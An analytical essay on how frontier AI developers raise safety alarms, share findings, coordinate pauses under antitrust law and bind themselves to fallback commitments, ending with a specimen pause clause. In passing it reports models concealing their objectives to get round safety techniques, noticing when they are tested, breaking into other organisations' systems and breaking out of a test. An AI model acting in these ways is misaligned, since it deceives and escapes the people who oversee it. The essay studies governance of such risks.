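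Anthropic gave some of its starkest warnings in its prospectus of 26 October, where it sought only investment. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks took up 93 of the document's 335 pages, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An expert on share offerings told CBS that long lists of risks are common. Investors may sue over a risk that a company leaves out, so the length of the list is weak evidence.

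Some of the admissions are more informative. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company also wrote that its models increasingly perform its safety research. In an earlier draft, which Reuters saw and Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes, the company called the models' awareness of tests "a significant limitation" on judging their safety. These statements come closer than any of Amodei's essays to the evidence that Anthropic promised in 2023 to gather and publicise. Yet the company presented them as risks to its business and did not ask governments or rivals to act on them.

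Investors bought the shares anyway, and Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times. That doesn't show that they disbelieved the warning. Unlike a warning about lawsuits or a smaller disaster, a warning of extinction gives a selfish investor no reason to avoid the shares, because someone who avoided them would be no better off if AI destroyed humanity.

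Critics raised the fourth alarm, about Anthropic itself, on 18 November. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the campaign. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and Fields medallists.

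The signatories asked people to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power, which is too vague to act on. Two founders of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks, signed and went further on the institute's site. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and to push for binding laws that would make them stop too. Anyone can see whether Anthropic meets these demands.

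Most of the evidence on the institute's page comes from public records that readers can check, such as Anthropic's prospectus and METR's finding that progress at the company had nearly doubled in speed. This evidence supports the charge of inconsistency better than the claim that the next model is dangerous. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) makes a similar point about the MisAnthropic letter, which criticizes the company's conduct but is not a technical test of its models.

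Anthropic's record share sale went ahead the next day. At the Nasdaq opening bell, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports that on 25 November he conceded that recursive self-improvement might need limits and that it would not be safe to let Claude design its successors alone, but did not say where the limit should lie. He was answering criticism from rival executives, and there is no public evidence that the signatories changed his mind.

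### Warnings from a company that is still building

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic's executives of having "two faces", warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors of a competitive advantage. AP reports that sceptics see talk of threats to humanity as a sales pitch that makes the products seem all-powerful. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested in 2025 that Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed this and had argued for a transparency standard that would cover Anthropic too, according to *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* in Tom's Hardware.

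The advertising theory fits vague warnings about immense power better than it fits admissions of failure. A safety researcher's statement that his employer has no plan for controlling its future products will attract few customers. A story about a model that broke out of its test could be both an admission and an advertisement, since it reveals poor controls and impressive abilities.

Outsiders can test whether a company wants rules that favour it by looking at which rules it supports. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer, itself included, and that governments try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A company trying to crush small competitors with paperwork would be unlikely to recommend that. Its record on bills is less reassuring. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and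 New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and the Future of Life Institute faults it for withholding support from an earlier California bill until legislators had removed key provisions.

The critics have interests too. The signatories include a co-founder of xAI, a co-founder of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, alongside the leaders of groups that want a pause. They can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading while disagreeing about whether AI should speed up, so their agreement gives a government no guidance on what to do about the technology.

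A company's warning about AI can be true even if it serves the company's interests. Anthropic argued in 2023 that only people working with the most capable models could gather convincing evidence of their dangers, so it had planned from the beginning to build these models while warning about them. But if a company keeps training models, many people will assume that its leaders privately think the risk is tolerable. Outsiders cannot see whether the leaders actually believe that the danger is grave and that stopping on their own would not reduce it.

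How a company divides its resources is easier to judge. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. That figure leaves out safety work that needs little computing. Still, a company that moved a much larger share of its computing power to safety when it raised an alarm would be more convincing than one that published another essay.

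### Whether repetition weakens an alarm

If a company issues a warning every few months whatever it finds, listeners learn almost nothing from the next one. In the terms of the table above, they are as likely to hear it when the danger is real as when it isn't, so it shouldn't change their belief about the danger.

The public was still listening to warnings about AI in 2026. Coxon's posts reached more people than most political speeches do, even though he was far from the first insider to resign over safety and company leaders had been making similar statements for years. The posts came weeks after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave readers a concrete reason to pay attention. However, the posts' reach doesn't show how many readers believed them, and the lack of federal legislation since then could reflect the president's opposition as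 easily as public fatigue.

New findings can keep a warning from losing its force. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its automated R&D threshold was new information, whereas its general remarks about existential risk were not. A developer could also decide in advance what its alarm will look like, so that people can distinguish it from ordinary commentary. It might reserve the word "alarm" for a notice that names a finding, is signed by an outside evaluator and makes a dated request. Its chief executive could then keep publishing essays without weakening the alarm.

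Executives who fear raising a false alarm may keep waiting for better evidence, which is risky because, as Anthropic itself expected, the signs might come suddenly. A false alarm would damage the company's credibility, but some false alarms are worth accepting if the alternative is staying silent about a model that can deceive its testers. A mistaken alarm would do less harm if the notice stated how uncertain the company was and what result would lead it to withdraw the alarm.

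### Who inside the company may speak

The chief executive has the strongest reasons to delay an alarm, so it matters whether other people can raise one. Under its policy, Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and minimally redacted versions with all regular-clearance staff, so many people can notice when the public version leaves out something important.

Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms, which forbid people to criticise a company, in a way that could discourage current or former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer cannot cover safety concerns or prevent anyone from revealing that the clause exists. These commitments protect a warning like Coxon's, but they do not explicitly allow employees to publish the confidential test results that outsiders would need to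 check it.

Employees can also report suspected policy breaches internally, anonymously if they wish. The recipients include the responsible scaling officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, the possible recipients must include a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation, and update the board on all reports quarterly. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

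This channel works for broken rules, so an employee who thinks the company is about to do something dangerous without breaking its policy has no breach to report. That could easily happen under the current policy, which imposes no duty to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards. The employee could write to the state attorney general, as California law allows, or resign and speak publicly, as Coxon did. Anthropic could add another option by letting a set number of the 200 employees who read the full Risk Report require the board to answer a safety concern in public, even if no one had broken a rule.

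## Sharing safety findings with rivals and reviewers

A developer can choose who receives its safety findings, whereas an employee who publishes confidential test results reaches everyone, including people who would misuse them. The developer can send a finding to rival companies, whose models may have the same fault, or to outside reviewers, who can check whether the finding is right. Either way, the developer keeps its lead unless the finding also helps a rival build a more capable model.

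### Four kinds of finding

A developer's risk from sharing findings depends on what it shares. In the table below, a misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

| Finding | Who gains | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a model is misaligned | Rivals that train models in similar ways; officials deciding whether to act | How capable an unreleased model is, and how the developer trained it |
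| A method that reduces risk | Rivals, and everyone exposed to their models | A way to make models more useful as well as safer; the design of a safeguard, which attackers could study |
| An incident report | Companies with the same weakness; the victims | A weakness that nobody has fixed yet |
| Evaluation results | Anyone comparing developers | Test questions, which a developer could train on; techniques for drawing out a dangerous ability |

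Incident reports are often the easiest safety findings to share, because the company can fix the fault first. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. For 11 months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not cover these contractor chats. A rival needs no technical detail to check whether its own filters cover its contractors.

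Methods are harder to judge because some make models more useful as well as safer. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, and a better version of that technique would improve both the safety and the usefulness of a careless rival's models. In the earlier example of developers A, B and C, the joint risk falls from 16.2 to 13.4 per cent if A shares a method that cuts B's and C's risks by a fifth. If A instead pauses alone and nobody reacts, it falls to 14.5 per cent. The gain from sharing disappears if the method also speeds B and C up enough to raise their risks by a quarter. A developer could therefore freely share a better way of catching agents that send unauthorised messages, but should be more careful with a general improvement in training.

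This calculation assumes that B and C adopt the method. They might well do so even after refusing to pause, because a free safeguard would burden them much less than a delay.

Evidence of misalignment is the most sensitive of the four. The hypothetical developer could tell its rival which signs made its staff distrust the model's good behaviour in tests, and how to look for them. It would not have to explain how it trained the model or how well the model performs.

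### The coordinated pausing scheme

The idea that one developer's failed test should stop the others dates to 2023, when *Coordinated pausing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a five-step scheme.

1. The developer or an outside auditor tests each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design a biological weapon.
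2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer treats similar models the same way, restricts access to any already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from the company itself, from a public announcement, or from a third party such as an auditor that they all use. They pause their own work on similar models.
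4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. The others take corresponding measures where they need to.
5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting it higher than the threshold that triggered the pause, for example by requiring a harder and more varied set of tests.

A failed test starts this process, but the hypothetical developer's model passes its tests, and the staff don't trust the result. The scheme would therefore help only if an inconclusive test counted as a failure. Alaga and Schuett focus on dangerous abilities, although they think many of the same considerations apply to alignment tests.

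They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause. In an article for the legal publication Lawfare, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers how each would hold up under US antitrust law, which protects competition between companies.

| Version | What enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
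|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Little, because nobody has made an agreement |
| Agreement among developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together | High; a court might condemn it whatever its purpose |
| Shared auditor | The auditor, under separate contracts | The auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
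| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Largely disappears |

Alaga and Schuett regard the voluntary version as a stopgap. They think governments should eventually require pauses by law, and that until then a shared auditor best balances what would be good for society with what companies might accept.

The scheme's proposers acknowledge its weaknesses. Nobody has tried it, so their case for it rests on plausibility. They leave open what counts as a failed test or a similar model, which are probably the two points companies would dispute most. A developer might train its models to pass the tests, release a different version from the one the auditor saw, or break a contract and pay the penalty. The company in the lead might trigger a pause dishonestly to protect its position, and a company that is behind might do so to catch up. If developers kept improving their methods during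 the pause, capabilities could jump when it ended.

Alaga and Schuett considered the worry about China overblown, partly because Chinese companies then had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason is weaker now that the American lead is only months.

### What remains when a rival refuses

The hypothetical developer can carry out most of the scheme without its rival's consent: it can test its model, hold it back, send a notice and investigate the fault. But the rival does not pause, and it may release a comparable model before the developer reaches the safety threshold, so the rule for resuming no longer works as Alaga and Schuett intended. A fallback commitment therefore needs a second end condition for that case, like the one in the first section.

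The notice is useful even if a rival refuses to stop. The rival may still run a test that takes a few days, particularly if the notice explains what to look for. It also cannot claim later that it did not know about the danger, which could matter to a regulator or a court. If several other companies do pause, Alaga and Schuett expect the one that refuses to face public pressure.

However, a rival that receives a notice also learns that the leader is in difficulty, and might speed up to take advantage. The leader can limit this risk by describing the fault without saying how long it expects to wait. The rival will also learn less if an auditor sends the warning without naming the company, although it could probably guess which one, since there are only a few frontier developers.

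### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that pauses or publishes a finding on its own has made no agreement, so it generally doesn't violate Section 1. If competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products, they are limiting output, and US courts ordinarily hold such agreements illegal without considering the reasons for them.

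A court might instead weigh the pause's benefits to competition against the harm, but Felstead doubts that safety would count as a benefit. He cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

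The most effective joint pauses also carry the most legal risk. Companies are more likely to keep a pause if they commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defectors, but Felstead points out that each of these steps also helps to prove that an agreement exists.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies can make their commitments without discussing them with each other, and can pass on warnings through an auditor or regulator. They also say a company that tells a rival about a dangerous ability should not mention its own plans to pause or encourage the rival to pause. On that advice, the invented developer should send its rival only the finding, and ask the government to make both companies wait. US law generally protects appeals to government, even when competitors make them jointly.

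Conditional promises are harder to classify. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in an essay on recursive self-improvement that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Anthropic made that statement on its own, but if every rival published the same promise and they all then paused, a plaintiff could argue that the promises together formed an agreement.

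US authorities could reduce this uncertainty. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain what safety coordination the law allows. By late June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors and received several requests to protect joint safety work, but had not issued new guidelines. The reported terms of the September White House accord include no assurance on joint pauses.

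Even a clear statement from both agencies would not bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases. A law that required developers to stop at a given capability threshold would work better, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

Competition law is not a good reason to withhold safety findings. Felstead's 2025 paper discusses limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging competitively sensitive information. A description of how a model deceived its testers involves none of these if the company leaves out release dates, prices and computing budgets. But Felstead warns that the possibility of a competition case can discourage companies from collaborating, even when their fears are not well founded.

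### What developers already share

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders cannot tell what members are supposed to report, how soon, or whether anyone has used the agreement to warn of a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett had wanted the Forum to go much further and require members to commit to pausing.

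In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. The companies tested models that were already on sale, so neither had to reveal an unreleased one. In an earlier survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, this kind of scrutiny between companies was among the least popular proposals, with an average score of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, although respondents from AI companies rated it higher, at 1.2.

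Cross-testing is also possible without an agreement. The hypothetical developer could buy access to its rival's released model, test it for the suspected fault, and send the rival the results, if the rival's terms of use allow this. It could not test the rival's unreleased model this way, though that is the model that matters most.

Reviewers can see unreleased models. Amodei promised in September to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information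 or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

Some reviewers have worse terms. SecureBio, which is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers, and Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

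METR has also come close to acting as the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Under the GovAI scheme, the auditor would also have the right to tell one company that another's model had failed, and each company would then have a duty to stop. A developer could grant that right without the duty, by letting its evaluator warn the other companies about the developer's model. This would work as a fallback because it does not depend on rivals doing the same.

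Reviewers can leak too, and Alaga and Schuett expected auditors to have weaker defences than the companies they inspect. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. It becomes a more attractive target with each company that gives it confidential information.

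### Anthropic's redactions of METR's November report

Anthropic's redactions of METR's study illustrate the conflict between openness and speed. The study ran to about 100 pages before the company cut most of the key evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

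thezvi regrets that the analysis of bottlenecks was one of the missing parts. METR could still say that it had seen no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but readers who want to know whether the acceleration will continue have to trust METR on this.

McCandlish argued that the material would help others go faster, which is a good reason to keep it from rivals. A rival that read an explanation of what speeds up AI research would gain speed and very little protection. But he also called the material commercially sensitive. Both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one led to a particular cut.

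Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in a personal capacity, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, against relying on opaque judgement. She wrote that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for a reviewer to simply verify. METR's report supports her on one point, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, which is when a second group of readers is most valuable.

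Anthropic could keep the full 100 pages from its rivals but give them to another evaluator, or to the government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and let those readers say publicly whether they agreed with METR. It could also set a date for reconsidering each redaction, since a technique that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. McCandlish said the company was still weighing the pros and cons, but he did not commit to a review.

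The study was still worth doing. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR could tell because it had seen the private version and the underlying data, and it was free to publish the correction even though it could not show all its reasons. McCandlish has said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it. Under the October terms, Anthropic is no longer allowed to remove whatever is not public, so METR would have firmer grounds to challenge redactions on this scale.

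## What makes a fallback commitment hold

METR can challenge Anthropic's redactions only because Anthropic agreed to let it, and Anthropic could withdraw that agreement. Developers could withdraw most fallback commitments in the same way. A developer makes the promise before it has to give anything up, and the pressure to break it comes later, when a model is ready, a rival is close and customers are waiting.

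### Why a promise made in calm gives way

The developer usually decides for itself whether the trigger has occurred. Karnofsky describes the pressure to find that Anthropic's models had not crossed a threshold, and his account shows how this arrangement can distort the judgement of people who believe in the policy. The pressure grows as the company stands to lose more by declaring the trigger.

The developer can also change the promise beforehand. Anthropic widened its escape clause long before it needed it. In the 2023 text, as Williams and Freund point out, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would make a serious case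 to the US government for regulation. Someone who had read only the 2023 text would have expected the company to keep its restrictions in an ordinary commercial race, even after the second version no longer required it to.

Investors may have little direct power to stop a developer from pausing. Anthropic's public shareholders could not vote out managers who paused, because the seven founders keep control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may also weigh the public's interest against shareholders' returns. The financial pressure would come from its spending commitments. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company has about $131 billion in hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. It could afford a pause of a few months, but after several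 years it would be paying for computers that earned too little.

Suppose waiting two months would cost the hypothetical developer $3 billion, and openly breaking its promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust. It will probably break the promise. If it can quietly amend its policy first, it may lose only $300 million. The commitment will bind the company only if a breach costs more than $3 billion, or if the decision belongs to people who don't bear the cost of waiting. Neither will work if the company can still amend the policy in time.

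### Ways of binding a developer

| Means | Who can enforce it | What developers or governments have tried | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of a board or trust | Directors or trustees | Anthropic's board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
| Public notice of changes | Staff, press and public, by objecting | Anthropic publishes a change log | Notice has come with the change or after it |
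| Outside reviewers | The reviewer, by publishing | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company chooses them and can end their access |
| Contract | The other party, in court | Evaluators' terms of access | The parties can cancel it, and damages may be small |
| Statute | A regulator or attorney general | California, New York and the EU | Weak penalties, and no federal law in the United States |

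A board can hold a company to its promise only if its members don't share the managers' reasons for going ahead and the staff will accept its decision. OpenAI's board used its strongest power when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Anthropic, thezvi expects the Trust to take charge once enough founders have left, so its consent may be a stronger check later than it is now. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level, which would be a modest improvement with little downside.

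So far, public notice of changes to safety policies has not given people time to object before the changes take effect. California lets a large developer publish a material change to its safety framework, with its reasons, up to 30 days after making it. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on the day it took effect. Staff, evaluators and legislators could have influenced that change only if they had known of it earlier.

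Outside reviewers can tell the public when a company breaks a commitment, but Karpf doubts that they can do much more without a government behind them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators with the same skills and much lower pay to end up applying for them. He cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

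Events in 2026 support part of this criticism. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's August Risk Report, which an auditor controlled by the company would have been unlikely to do. But METR could not make Anthropic act on the finding.

A contract lets someone outside the company sue if it breaks its commitment. No frontier developer appears to have signed one that obliges it to pause, and such a contract would be hard to write. American courts generally won't enforce a penalty far larger than the other side's loss, and an evaluator loses almost nothing when a model goes on sale early. A rival would have more reason to sue, but a contract between rivals to hold back products would raise antitrust problems. An insurer might be a better partner because it would lose money in an accident and could make the developer's coverage depend on keeping the promise.

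The developer cannot cancel a statute, but a weak penalty may not change its behaviour. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 16 minutes of revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, or $900 million on a turnover of $30 billion.

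Congress has moved towards a federal law but has not passed one. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with four cosponsors from both parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the first discussion draft, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei argues that voluntary promises cannot cover everyone. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in his November essay, quoted by Axios. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he reasons that a single noncompliant company could endanger the public. He compares AI to aviation and medicines, where compliance is compulsory.

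Dario Amodei wants a law for frontier companies to rest on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) is a hostile commentary but summarises them in detail.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release. It publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable, through a defined procedure.
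3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits evaluators with employee-like access, who come from the government or from organisations it licenses.
4. **A speed limit.** A company waits, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can lengthen the wait substantially, and safety work would probably be exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency sets capability thresholds with matching safety requirements. It can block a model that passes a threshold without meeting them, even if the model poses no imminent danger.

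Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. In a passage thezvi quotes approvingly, he adds that a company should stay liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it complied with the law.

The waiting period shows why the proposal needs a law. Anthropic's 14-day wait uses a little under a quarter of a two-month lead. A developer that waited 60 days while its competitors did not could use up the whole lead, and a 90-day wait would exceed it. If the law made every American company wait, they could keep their positions relative to one another. The law would not bind China, but researchers would keep working with their older models during the wait, so they would lose less than 60 or 90 days of progress.

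For the same reason, some critics think the wait is too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI calls it "too fast" and says that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. By the same arithmetic as for the 14-day wait, a 90-day wait sets progress back by about 8 days if a new model makes research 10 per cent faster, and by 45 days if it doubles the speed. The wait would therefore slow an acceleration without preventing it, and prevention would depend mostly on the fifth principle. Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no figures for its thresholds.

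In September, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI could act on safety without legislation or an antitrust exemption, Huamani and Chan report. That is true of a company's own safeguards, but less true of a long delay that its rivals do not share.

### Who should write the limits

Amodei warned in the November essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His critics think he is still trying to write the rules for his own industry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf argues that Amodei has consistently called only for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requirements for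 testing and auditing that the company already does. The waiting period is a partial exception, because the law would impose a wait four to six times as long as Anthropic's own.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies shape rules to suit themselves. Axios reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. But Hot Air reproduces the complaint that a sample bill from Anthropic counted any model trained with 10^25 operations as a frontier model. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. A low threshold would cover some dangerous smaller models, but it would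 also support Sacks's complaint.

Anthropic's lobbying is the best evidence against it. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was the October draft that Calvin also criticised. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. That limit is incompatible with Amodei's fifth principle, which came a month later and would let an agency block models that pose no imminent danger.

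Bullock proposes a test in which somebody writes the bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his programme as possible one of his top priorities as chief executive, so a refusal would be easy to see.

Other critics worry about whoever enforces the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot yet reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so a regulator that approves models one at a time could give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". This is a strong case against relying on approval alone, and it applies to a company's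 own evaluators as much as to the government's.

A legislature can take a developer's proposal and still set the numbers, exemptions and penalties itself. Those details determine how much the developer has to give up, so the developer should not write them.

### Fixed lines and flexible goals

A developer can make a fixed promise, such as not releasing a model until an evaluator approves it, or it can publish goals that it tries to reach. Anthropic moved towards goals when it rewrote its policy in February. It describes its Frontier Safety Roadmap as a set of ambitious goals rather than hard commitments, though it accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents the November measures as experiments that he hopes to formalise over time.

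Williams and Freund give the best argument for flexibility. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because it is honest. In a reply to Calvin that Zvi reproduces, Amodei also defends the rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

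Zuckerberg takes the argument further and makes no commitment. He says companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Meta did delay Muse, but releasing it on schedule wouldn't have broken any commitment.

Defenders of fixed lines reply that outsiders learn something from a commitment only if it could put the company at a disadvantage. Williams and Freund concede much of this. They say that under the old promise, releasing an unsafe model would have brought heavy public scrutiny, so dropping the promise makes such a release more likely. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their promises without adding Risk Reports as Anthropic did. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* argued more bluntly in September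 that "pacing" can mean almost anything "until somebody attaches a calendar to it".

The value of a fixed commitment depends on whether the company will keep it. If a company promises to wait five months but would keep that promise one time in five, the average wait is one month. If it promises two months and would keep that promise four times in five, the average wait is 1.6 months, and it breaks its word much less often. If the company instead decides afterwards how long to wait, outsiders cannot make these estimates.

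A fallback commitment should therefore be firmest about who decides, by what date and what they publish, and leave the choice of safety test flexible. Williams and Freund suggest a similar mix, saying that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for the goals in its Roadmap.

### A specimen clause for a two-month lead

The clause below would suit the hypothetical developer, with its two-month lead and five months of safety work. The company has put the clause in the safety framework it publishes under California law, named its evaluator in advance, and listed its main rivals in an annex.

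| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model has crossed a capability threshold; the named evaluator has not accepted the safety argument in writing; and at least one company in the annex has not publicly promised to hold back comparable models until they pass the same test. |
| Evidence | The evaluator receives the model and all test results within three days of asking. A rival's silence counts as no promise. If the company ends the evaluator's access, the trigger has occurred. |
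| Decision | Three non-executive directors rule within seven days of a written notice from the evaluator or the head of safety. If they do not rule in time, the trigger has occurred. |
| Pause | The company will not release the model, use it to improve other models or begin training a more capable one. Safety work on the model and sales of older models may continue. |
| Notice | Once the trigger has occurred, the company will send the finding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same day and ask for an answer within 30 days. It will send the companies in the annex the finding and nothing about its own plans. If the Center does not answer, it will brief members of Congress from both parties. |
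| Publication | Within 14 days of the written notice, the company will publish the finding, how certain it is, what it asks others to do, and the evaluator's signed opinion. |
| Resuming | Either the evaluator accepts the safety argument, or a company in the annex releases a model that matches this one on the listed tests. In the second case, the full board must vote to resume and publish its reasons first. |
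| Change | A change takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to any model whose training has begun. |

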